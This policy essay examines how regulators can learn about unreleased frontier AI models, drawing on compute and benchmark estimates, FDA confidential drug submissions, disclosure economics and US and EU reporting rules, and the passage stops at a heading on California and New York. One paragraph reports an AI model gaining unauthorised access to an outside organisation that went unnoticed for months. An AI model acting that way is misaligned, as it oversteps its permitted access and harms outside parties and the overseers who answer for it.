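When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed from the company's overall compute supply that training the model had taken around 10^27 operations. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the model's jump in capability, notes that the long-run trend in training compute pointed to about the same number. The essay reports finding no reliable estimates for recent models.

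On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations, and many took considerably less. Anthropic had made a similar correction in March 2025, when it said in a note posted by Willison (2025) that Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

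Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, immediately halved his estimate of the compute used for the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models, from about 50,000 H100s' worth (3 × 10^26 operations) to 25,000. He also pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers "most" of its models, so Mythos and Fable, the largest, may have used more than 10^26 operations. Greenblatt's guess about Mythos may therefore still be right.

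Outsiders could overestimate a model's training compute for two reasons. They may assume that a company devotes a large share of its chips to its best model when most are running experiments. They may also infer compute from benchmark scores without knowing how efficient the company's training methods are. If those methods get three times as much out of each operation, a model trained with 10^26 operations will score like an ordinary one trained with 3 × 10^26, and the curve relating scores to compute will give the larger number. Epoch's guide recommends comparing only models of similar algorithmic efficiency, but companies keep their efficiency secret.

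Epoch's widest interval would cover an error of this size. A speculative estimate of 10^27 allows for a true figure as low as 3 × 10^25. But a range that wide is of little use to an official who needs to know whether a model is dangerous.

### Why compute is a poor guide to capability

To estimate a model's capabilities, an official who knew its exact training compute would still need to know which methods the company had used. According to Kaplan, most of the recent growth in capabilities has come from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data that produce a stronger model from the same computation. Nesov guesses that methods new in 2026 gave roughly a threefold gain. If so, a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train early in the year would take only 10^26 with the new methods.

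California and New York define frontier models by a threshold of 10^26 operations, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Anthropic has argued since June for lowering such thresholds to 10^25. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 in a single run. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and later stages of training all use it. A company's total compute may therefore be a better indicator of how fast it can improve than of what its current model can do.

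Even a measurement of the model itself, such as pretraining loss, can mislead assessors about its capabilities. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. OpenAI published its losses in November 2026 and Anthropic followed. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902), but it scored 137 on Anthropic's index of general capability, while o3 scored 149. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a study for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. The improvement in capability scores had not sped up nearly as much, 机器之心 reports.

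### The capability trend

The other approach extrapolates from test results rather than compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number and gives more weight to the more informative ones. Epoch AI set the index's arbitrary scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that a model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score, that scores shift as new data come in, and that developers can train for the tests.

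Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the models that had led the index on release since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. The line rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier models. The America First Policy Institute estimates that undisclosed models have a two-month lead, which at this pace is worth about 2.3 points (14 × 2/12). The recent gap between open and closed models implied a faster pace, which would make the lead worth closer to 4 points.

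Most new leaders on the index have beaten the previous one by less than three points, but a single release can add more. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026 with a score of 174, five points above the previous record, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. The trend line for that week was at 168, with a 90% prediction interval from about 164.5 to 174, which is as wide as eight months of progress. An outsider using the trend to guess what Anthropic had internally that October would have had no reason to prefer 168 to 172, and so could not have told whether a hidden model existed.

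Anthropic's December disclosure allows a check. The company scores its models on its own version of the index, where Fable 5.2 gets 179.4. An unreleased model from September had already reached 181.8, two months before Fable 5.2 came out, and another from November scored 186.3. Anthropic's best released model had gained 9.5 points between June and November, so at that pace the November model's lead of 6.9 points was worth between three and four months. (The two scales are not interchangeable, so these numbers can't be placed on Epoch's trend line.)

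The industry trend can also mislead when applied to one company. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous LessWrong thread begun in 2024, argues that the industry's acceleration in 2024 was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models began improving faster only in late 2025. If so, applying the industry trend to Anthropic would have given wrong estimates for both periods.

Public scores can also understate how capable a company's models are. Fable 5's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on roughly 8% of tasks when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its benchmarks. Independent testers could not evaluate Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly.

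### Companies that release nothing

Safe Superintelligence has no public model, so it has no benchmark scores and can't be placed on the trend. It is also not among the five developers whose computing capacity Epoch estimates. In principle, an outsider could still ask what such a company can afford.

A developer's computing budget used to be a more useful test of whether it could have a frontier model. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 69 million H100-hours, which cost about $140 million if an H100 rents for $2 an hour. A start-up with $1 billion to spend on computing could pay for seven such runs. Before Anthropic's correction, an analyst who thought that frontier models took 10^27 operations would have estimated the cost at $1.4 billion and might have ruled the start-up out. The start-up would still need money for experiments, and it may not have the methods that make Anthropic's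 training efficient, so its budget shows only that a frontier model is possible.

### Results that companies choose to publish

Sometimes a company shows what an unreleased model can do by publishing the model's work. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that solve or make progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

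The manuscripts are much better evidence than a claim outsiders can't check, such as Khrushchev's exaggerations of his missile force, which he could keep up for years because nobody could count the missiles. A mathematician can check a proof without trusting the company that posted it, so the manuscripts established a minimum level of mathematical ability before anyone outside OpenAI could use the model.

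Public traces are a poor guide to a model's maximum capability. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model made progress on about 9% of them with very little elicitation, so more attempts might have raised that share. Without knowing how many problems OpenAI had tried, readers could not have told whether the model usually succeeded or failed.

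OpenAI also chose the subject, mathematics, which makes good publicity and does little direct harm. A company that found its model could break into banks would have strong reasons not to publish demonstrations. An official can reasonably infer from the proofs that the model reasons very well and that its cyber capabilities should be tested soon, but not how strong they are.

### What outside estimates are good for

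Outside estimates are most reliable as upper or lower limits. A company's released models and published proofs show the minimum it can do, and its chips limit how much computation one training run could have used. Outsiders can't convert that limit into a maximum for capability, because they don't know how efficient the company's methods are.

Public traces can also help check what a company says in private. If a developer tells a regulator that it trained nothing large in a quarter even though its computing bill doubled, the regulator can ask what the extra computing was for. The reason may be innocent, such as a surge in customers, but the developer would have to explain it, and officials could compare the explanation with records from the developer's suppliers.

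Finally, public traces can help a government decide where to look, especially abroad, where it cannot demand answers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This is good evidence that China's largest sites are far behind in scale, but weaker evidence about its models, because a training run of 10^26 operations needs only about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. Horinger could manage that if Colossus 2 has more than about 460,000 H100-equivalents.

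## How drug regulators use confidential submissions

Drug companies guard their processes and trial results closely, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can assess a new drug using the company's own evidence. Before selling a drug in the United States, a company must send the agency this evidence, including failed trials, and the agency keeps much of it confidential. Congress began requiring evidence of safety in 1938 and proof of effectiveness in 1962, so the system has a long record of successes and failures.

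### From the first human trial to a decision

The FDA learns about most new drugs years before they go on sale. Before a company tests a drug on people, it has to file the results of animal tests, a description of how it makes the drug and a plan for the first human trial. The trial may begin 30 days later unless the agency objects, and the agency can halt it later if it proves too dangerous.

Human trials usually have three phases. Phase 1 tests safety in a few dozen people, phase 2 looks for signs of benefit and a suitable dose in up to a few hundred patients, and phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands more. In each trial's protocol, the company states which outcome it will measure and how it will analyse the results. Companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use in an application, and must later report the results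 of the planned analysis (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008, *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*).

Fixing the analysis in advance prevents a common kind of self-deception. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a trial measures 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking favourable by luck. A company that chose its main outcome after seeing the results would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of finding a favourable one to report, compared with 5% if it had to name the outcome beforehand.

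Companies also submit the raw data for each patient, and FDA statisticians run their own analyses of it. If they had only the company's summary, they could do little more than look for inconsistencies. The patient records let them see who dropped out of the trial and whether the drug's benefit disappears when the analysis includes those patients.

Inspectors then visit the factories and some of the hospitals and clinics that ran the trials, where they compare the submitted data with patients' medical records. In 2007, the health department's inspector general estimated that the FDA had inspected only about 1% of trial sites over the previous several years.

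The FDA aims to decide on a standard application for a new active ingredient within ten months of accepting it for review. It either approves the drug or sends a "complete response letter" explaining why it cannot approve the drug in its present form.

The company bears the burden of proof. Before it can sell a drug, it has to show the FDA that the drug is safe for its intended use and, with "substantial evidence" from well-controlled trials, that it works. A gap in the data therefore costs the company money, which gives it a strong reason to fill the gap quickly. If a regulator had to prove danger before it could act, the company would gain by delaying its answers.

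### How the agency keeps secrets

An FDA employee who leaks a company's trade secret can go to prison. Federal law (21 U.S.C. 331(j)) makes it a crime for anyone to reveal, or use for their own advantage, a secret method or process they learned through the agency's legal powers. They may share it with other officials in the health department and with courts hearing cases under the same law. The FDA cannot use this provision to withhold information from Congress.

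FDA regulations generally bar the agency from releasing trade secrets or confidential commercial information to the public. 21 CFR 20.61 defines a trade secret as a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that a company uses to make its product and that took innovation or substantial effort to produce. "Confidential commercial information" is broader and covers valuable business data that companies customarily keep private.

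Under 21 CFR 314.430, the FDA generally may not reveal even that an application exists until it approves the drug, unless the company has already made the application public. After approval, the agency can publish its reviewers' reports with the secrets blacked out, but manufacturing methods normally stay confidential. A similar rule would suit undisclosed AI models.

Sometimes a company applying for drug approval doesn't know everything about its own product. A firm that makes tablets may buy the active ingredient from a chemical supplier, and the supplier may worry that the firm would copy its manufacturing process or take it to a cheaper supplier. The supplier can send a description of the process directly to the FDA in a drug master file, and give the tablet maker a letter that allows the agency to consult the file. FDA reviewers read the file when an application relies on it, but the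 agency does not approve the file itself. If the reviewers find a problem, they send the details to the supplier and tell the tablet maker only that the file is deficient.

The same arrangement could be useful in AI, where many companies build products on models they did not develop. A bank's software supplier could refer a regulator to the model developer's confidential test results without seeing them itself.

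### What the files showed about antidepressants

Turner and colleagues used the FDA's files to find out how much trial evidence the public was missing. They obtained the agency's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004, some through freedom of information requests and some from its website. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The researchers then searched for a journal article on each trial, and wrote to the manufacturers when they could not find one.

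The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, meaning that the drug beat the placebo on the outcome named in the protocol. It judged 24 negative and 12 questionable. What happened to a trial afterwards depended heavily on this judgement:

| FDA's judgement | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Questionable | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
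| Negative | 5 | 3 | 16 | 24 |
| Total | 48 | 3 | 23 | 74 |

Anyone reading the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently successful. In the FDA's files, 38 of 74 (51%) were successful. The 11 trials that the journals presented more favourably than the FDA had all missed their planned main outcome. Nine of the articles left that result out altogether, and two gave it less prominence than a more flattering one. (Whether an article "conveyed" success is partly a matter of opinion, as the researchers acknowledge.)

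They also compared effect sizes, meaning the difference between the average results on the drug and on the placebo, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients' results vary. Across all 12 drugs, the effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of 32%. For individual drugs, the increase ranged from 11% to 69%. If patients' results follow a normal curve, a random patient on the drug would do better than a random patient on placebo about 59% of the time by the FDA's figures and 61% by the journals'. That difference is fairly small, but readers of the journals were much more wrong about how reliably the drugs beat placebo, since about half the trials had failed to show it clearly.

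The FDA's staff could judge the evidence better than the journals' reviewers, without needing to be cleverer, because they had a complete list of trials and knew what each was designed to measure. Readers of OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts needed the same kind of list.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials to journals or the journals had rejected them. Freedom of information requests did not give outsiders everything the FDA had. When researchers requested its files on six antidepressants for *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, the agency's release omitted the average changes in patients' scores for nine trials in which the drug had shown no significant benefit. The researchers found four of the nine on a manufacturer's website.

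Reporting has since improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the exercise in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022), using 30 trials of four newer drugs. By their count, the share of unsuccessful trials that journals reported accurately rose from 11% to 47%, and the exaggeration of the effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05. In 2005, medical journals had begun to require advance registration of trials, and a 2007 law made companies report many results publicly. Those changes probably helped, but the study could not isolate their effect.

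### Ranbaxy's false data

A complete file is of little use if the company lies in it. Ranbaxy, a large Indian maker of generic drugs, did so for years. In May 2013 its US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felony charges and admitted making material false statements to the FDA and selling substandard drugs from two Indian factories, according to Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013). It paid $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims, according to the US health department's inspector general in *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013).

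Some of the lies were about stability tests, which show how long a drug lasts on the shelf. Companies are supposed to test stored samples several months apart. Ranbaxy ran some of these tests on the same day or within a few days of each other and gave the FDA false dates. A reviewer who saw only the paperwork would have had little chance of telling the false dates from real ones.

The FDA learned of problems with Ranbaxy's data from Dinesh Thakur, a former executive who had helped investigate the data inside the company and who contacted the agency in 2005. Inspectors visited one of the factories the next year, and in 2008 the FDA barred more than 30 of the company's drugs from import. A later agreement required Ranbaxy to ensure that its data were accurate and to accept extra oversight by a third party (Jamaica Observer, *Drug manufacturer agrees to US$500 million penalty*, 2013). The court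 unsealed a whistleblower's lawsuit on the day Ranbaxy pleaded guilty (Eban, *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling ‘adulterated drugs’*, 2013).

Nearly eight years passed between Thakur's warning and the plea. The FDA had the power to enter factories and examine laboratory records, but it still needed an insider to tell it where to look, and then a long time to prove the case. An AI regulator that relied only on written submissions would be less likely to catch a developer that reported tests it had not run.

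### The Tamiflu dispute

Confidential files also do not help officials who cannot read them. From the mid-2000s, governments stockpiled the antiviral drug oseltamivir, which Roche sells as Tamiflu, to prepare for an influenza pandemic. Britain alone spent £424 million. One of their main reasons was the belief that the drug prevented complications such as pneumonia and reduced hospital admissions.

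That belief depended heavily on a 2003 article that pooled ten trials, of which only two had appeared in full in journals. In 2009 Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, pointed this out to Cochrane, a network of researchers who review medical evidence, which had relied on the article in its own work. Tom Jefferson and other Cochrane reviewers asked Roche for the data. Roche offered some of it under a confidentiality agreement, which the reviewers refused to sign. They spent about four years trying to get the full reports. European regulators released part of the material in 2011, and Roche handed over the rest in 2013.

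Cochrane's 2014 review, based on these reports, found that oseltamivir shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. It found no good evidence of fewer hospital admissions. Roche disagreed, and a 2015 *Lancet* analysis that the company helped to fund found fewer chest complications and admissions among patients with confirmed influenza. Access to the data allowed both sides to argue in public but did not settle the dispute.

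The FDA had been cautious from early on, telling doctors in the approved label that the drug had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial complications. Meanwhile the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, part of the same department, cited evidence that the drug did reduce complications. Two offices could likewise reach different conclusions about an AI system if one received the developer's test results and the other, responsible for protecting hospitals or power stations, had to rely on press releases.

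### Publishing trial reports in Europe

The Tamiflu dispute helped persuade the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union, to publish companies' clinical reports itself. Its Policy 0070 covers nearly all trial data in applications submitted after 1 January 2015, with exceptions for commercially confidential material, according to Citeline's *Wait over for landmark EMA policy on trial data access*. The EMA does not yet publish individual patients' records under the policy.

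Publication has been intermittent. The EMA suspended it in 2018 while preparing to move from London to Amsterdam, and planned to resume in September 2023 (Pink Sheet, *EMA Looks For Efficiencies For Companies*). At first the relaunched policy applied mainly to drugs with new active substances. The EMA then proposed to cover all new applications, including refused and withdrawn ones, except those for generics and close copies of biological drugs (Quigley 2024, *Clinical data publication*). That expansion began in May 2025, according to Instem's *Navigating the New EMA Policy 0070 Step 2*.

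Companies complained that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) gave them too little warning to prepare redactions, and some sued to keep their reports confidential. In January 2020 the EU's highest court rejected two companies' argument that such reports are presumed confidential as a whole. A company must explain which passages would harm it if published and why, and the EMA makes the final decision. This division seems sensible because the company knows its secrets best but has an incentive to redact too much.

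### Publishing refusal letters in the United States

For most of its history, the FDA did not publish its refusals of drugs that were still unapproved, and companies announced them in their own words. In a 2015 study, FDA researchers compared 61 refusal letters with the companies' press releases. The agency had given 687 reasons, and the press releases reflected only 93 of them, about 14%, as the advocate Josh Morrison recounts in Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. When the FDA published its first batch of letters in July 2025, it said that companies had failed to disclose its requests for new safety or efficacy trials about 40% of the time.

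That batch concerned drugs the FDA had since approved. In September 2025 the agency released 89 more letters, about pending or withdrawn applications, and promised to publish future ones promptly. Investors could now compare what a company told them with what the FDA had told the company. Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) warned companies that discrepancies could turn up in lawsuits.

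The FDA's policy of publishing drug rejection letters in real time had a weak legal basis. CSPI (2026), a consumer advocacy group, points out that the FDA had previously held that it could not publish such letters without changing its regulations. In April 2026 a law firm petitioned against the policy on behalf of an unnamed drug company, and the agency stopped publishing the letters. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026), the firm complained that companies had too little say in the process and that some published letters contained confidential details. Eva Temkin, a lawyer, argued at an industry meeting in June that publication broke the FDA's own rules and federal administrative law, and might hinder discussions between the agency and companies (reported by Eglovitch (2026) in *Expert*).

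Some in the industry objected, but John Quisel, the head of Disc Medicine, published his company's refusal letter alongside the announcement and told investors he was proud to be part of the new standard, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner who had considered publishing the letters, said the obstacle in his time was the staff needed to redact them, not the industry's objections.

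The FDA confirmed in July 2026 that it had paused publication of complete response letters, resumed publication days later, and planned to propose a rule in October that would widen the commissioner's discretion. It also asked Congress for explicit authority (Craven, 2026, *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*). On 2 October the agency repeated its commitment to openness in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (FDA, 2026). By 12 November it appeared to have stopped publishing the letters again (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

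The petition's procedural complaint is reasonable, and the EMA's method of asking companies to justify redactions would address much of it. But the larger mistake was starting to publish before settling whether the law allowed it. Legislators who want the public to see part of what AI companies submit would do better to write the conditions for publication into the law from the start. Companies could then take them into account when they file, and new leadership at the agency would be less likely to reverse the policy.

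### What carries over to AI

The FDA's early oversight is especially relevant to undisclosed models. A regulator that first heard about a model when its developer applied to sell it would miss the weeks or months in which the developer's staff were already using it. This would be like a drug agency learning about a compound only after the company had given it to thousands of people. An AI version of the human-trial application would require developers to notify the regulator before their staff began using a new model widely, and would give officials a short period to object.

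Registering tests in advance would also help. A developer could tell the regulator which dangerous capabilities it planned to test for, with which tools and how many attempts, and then submit every transcript, which would prevent it from reporting only the most reassuring results. However, AI developers and drug companies have different incentives. A drug company wants its drug to work, so it tries to design a trial sensitive enough to detect a benefit. A developer testing whether its model can help make a biological weapon would usually prefer the model to fail, and can make failure more likely by putting less effort into the test.

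Tests for drug side effects are a closer parallel to tests for dangerous AI capabilities, because in both the company hopes to find nothing. If none of 300 patients suffers liver failure, the company can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1% (roughly 3 divided by the number of patients). By the same rule, 100 failed attempts at a hacking task show that the success rate per attempt is probably below 3%. The drug result applies to future patients if they resemble those in the trial, but the hacking result applies only to the tools and prompts the tester used.

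Drugs are also much easier to define than models. A tablet sold next year contains the same molecule as the one in the trial, and a company that wants to change how it makes the tablet may need the FDA's permission first. AI developers revise their models frequently, and customers connect them to new tools. In 2022 Congress partly solved this problem for medical devices by letting the FDA approve a plan of future changes in advance, so that the company can make them without applying again. By May 2024 the agency had authorised more than 800 devices that use AI or machine learning, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models.

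Most of those devices do one job, such as finding signs of a stroke on a scan, so the FDA can compare their answers with doctors'. A general model that writes software, gives legal advice and answers questions about viruses has no comparable endpoint. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, and the FDA accepts that it has not tested those uses. Nearly all uses of a frontier model would be untested in the same way.

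Speed is another difficulty. By the time a ten-month review finished, the model would be well behind its competitors, and the developer's staff might already be using its successor.

### Proposals for an FDA for AI

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that would set standards for algorithms and keep some of the riskiest off the market until it had approved them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, drew on the FDA's methods in *Safe before sale* (2023), which recommended requiring developers of advanced models to show a regulator at several stages that their models are safe.

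*Certified Safe* is a more recent and more cautious argument for approval. It contains three recommendations that governments should treat as urgent, and four more that they should seriously pursue before applying approval rules to frontier models. It draws on Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard who has written extensively about the FDA, and Carson Ezell, who had examined the idea earlier that year in *An FDA for AI?*

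Carpenter and Ezell doubted that a simple copy of the FDA would work. They thought officials would struggle to define the product they were approving, that nobody could yet estimate how likely many of the harms were, and that several companies might share responsibility for one system. They also noted that harm from AI could spread well beyond the person using it, whereas a bad drug mainly hurts those who take it. They thought better testing methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems.

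Economists raise a different objection, that approval delays good products as well as bad ones. Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 drug law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the American market, although others have attributed much of the fall to different causes. Unlike patients harmed by a drug the FDA approved, who can complain, those who would have benefited from a delayed drug usually never know. Requiring approval for every frontier model would delay them all, including the many that turn out to be harmless.

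A government could adopt the drug system's methods of gathering information without requiring approval before sale. It could require early notice, registered tests, raw results and inspections, and protect what it received with criminal penalties for leaks. But it would lack the FDA's strongest means of getting answers, which is that a drug company can't sell its drug until it answers the agency's questions. An AI company that can release its model anyway will answer fully only if refusing has some other consequence, such as a large fine or a court order.

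## Reports that AI developers file with governments

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied what firms disclose voluntarily. Their answer depends largely on whether officials can be sure the firm has any evidence.

### Why silence should look bad

Suppose that a model's danger is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and that each firm has learned its own model's number from tests. A firm can show officials the results or withhold them, but it cannot fake them. Every firm wants its model to look as safe as possible.

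If danger were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and all the firms stayed silent, officials would assume the average, 0.5. Any firm with a lower number would then gain by showing its results. That would leave only firms between 0.5 and 1 silent, so officials would assume 0.75. Firms below 0.75 would then gain by disclosing too, raising the assumption to 0.875, and so on until every firm except the most dangerous had a reason to disclose. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument, often called unravelling, in 1981. If it worked in practice, a government could get firms to disclose just by punishing lies.

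Unravelling stops early if disclosing test results harms a firm whatever they show, as Robert Verrecchia pointed out in 1983. An AI developer's results, for example, may reveal its methods to competitors. If disclosure harms a firm as much as looking 0.1 more dangerous would, the most dangerous 20% of firms stay silent (in this example, the share that stays silent is twice the harm). If a promise of confidentiality reduces the harm to 0.02, only 4% stay silent. Confidential filing can therefore bring in more evidence even when it is voluntary.

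Officials also have to be suspicious enough when a developer says nothing, and people often aren't. In a laboratory experiment that Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021, some players knew a secret number and could reveal it or say nothing, and others had to guess it. The guessers were too generous to players who said nothing, so players with bad numbers benefited from hiding them.

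### When a firm may have nothing to report

A firm may also be silent because it has no results to report. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this possibility is enough to stop the unravelling, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed the argument in 1988.

Suppose now that each firm has test results with probability q, and that a firm without results cannot prove that it has none. Firms with results show them if their danger is below some threshold t, and hide them if it is above. Officials who meet a silent firm may be dealing with either kind:

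- A share 1 − q of all firms have no results, and their average danger is 0.5.
- A share q(1 − t) have results and are hiding them, and their average danger is (1 + t)/2.

A firm at the threshold t looks equally dangerous whether it discloses its danger level or stays silent, so t must equal the average danger of the silent firms. This gives (1 − qt²) / (2(1 − qt)) = t, which simplifies to qt² − 2t + 1 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is t = (1 − √(1 − q)) / q.

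With q = 0.75, t is 2/3, so the most dangerous third of the firms with results hide them. Out of 100 firms, 50 show their results, 25 hide them and 25 have none. Officials assume a danger of 0.67 for each of the 50 silent firms. This is too high for the firms without results, whose average is 0.5, and too low for the firms hiding results, whose average is 0.83.

Even slight doubt about whether a firm has tested lets a surprising number of firms hide their results. When the probability that a firm has tested, q, is 0.9, 24% of firms with results hide them. The share is still 9% at q = 0.99, and at q = 1 no firm benefits from staying silent.

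A government can therefore learn more by making testing compulsory, because officials then know that a firm that reports nothing has results to report. Requiring firms to report only what they already know may backfire. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985 that a firm that must disclose its results but need not test may prefer not to test.

Developers sometimes fail to report an incident because they do not know about it. One of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation in April 2026, and the company did not notice for about three months. It began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to the letter from Rep. Casar's office. If a regulator had asked Anthropic in June whether its models had broken into anything, an honest employee would have said that the company knew of no such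 case.

The theory also assumes that a test reveals how dangerous a model is. An AI developer can satisfy a duty to test with one prompt and one attempt, which will miss much of the danger, so the law needs to specify how much elicitation counts as a test.

### Four sets of rules

Developers have faced, or will soon face, four main sets of filing duties in the United States and Europe. They differ mainly in who must file, whether they cover models before release, and what happens to a firm that lies.

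| | US rule under Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | October 2023 to January 2025 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Who files | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million |
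| What and when | Training activities, security and test results; quarterly under a proposed rule | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold; a model report by release; serious incidents without undue delay; other records on request | A summary of risk from internal use, normally every three months; incidents within 15 days | Incidents within 72 hours |
| Undisclosed models | Yes, from training onwards | Disputed | Yes, above the threshold | Yes, above the threshold |
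| Who may read it | The Commerce Department and other federal officials | The AI Office, national authorities and experts bound to confidentiality | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Penalty for falsehood | Up to five years in prison under the general law on false statements | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

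### The American rule of 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government collect information from industry, to require reports from anyone training a sufficiently large model or planning to. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training activities, who held the weights, how they protected them, and what their red-team tests had found. (A red team attacks a model to find out what harm it can do.)

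Training triggered the reporting duty, whether or not the developer ever sold the model. In September 2024 the department proposed a detailed rule that would have required developers to file reports every quarter. They would have declared any qualifying training run planned for the next six months, so the government would often have known about a model before it existed. Officials could have asked follow-up questions, which developers would have had 30 days to answer.

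Critics objected that Congress had written the Defense Production Act for wars and shortages, and that using it to supervise a new industry stretched the law. Defenders of the order replied that the Commerce Department had long used the same power to survey industries important to defence, and that the order required only information. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, in January 2025, before the department had finished the detailed rule, and no court ruled on the dispute.

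Even if the rule had survived, it might have missed many of the models that matter now, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below its threshold.

### The EU's files and reports

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. The documentation includes the model's design, training process, computation used and evaluation results. Providers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's training reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Article 55 then requires the provider to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents.

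Under Article 91, the AI Office can demand these documents and any further information it needs to check compliance. It can fine a firm for not answering or for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists the stronger measures available, up to asking a provider to withdraw a model from the market. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these powers as among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

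The most useful regular filing is the "model report" required by the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, must give the AI Office this report by the time they release a model with systemic risk. It covers what the model can do, how the developer tested it, how hard the testers tried to draw out its abilities, and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. This is far more than California requires, but officials normally receive the report at release and so read it afterwards.

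Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. A regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 adds rules on who may see the file in cases that could end in a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Commission says the AI Office can also get help from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, each of whom has signed a declaration of confidentiality.

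The Act's coverage of undisclosed models is much less clear. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, suggests that a model counts as on the market if its developer uses it internally in a way that is essential to a product or affects people's rights. On that reading, a model that writes code for a chatbot might count, while one that only designs experiments might not. But Article 55 requires developers to address risks from the development of their models as well as their sale, which would be hard to do if the Act covered nothing before release.

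### California and New York

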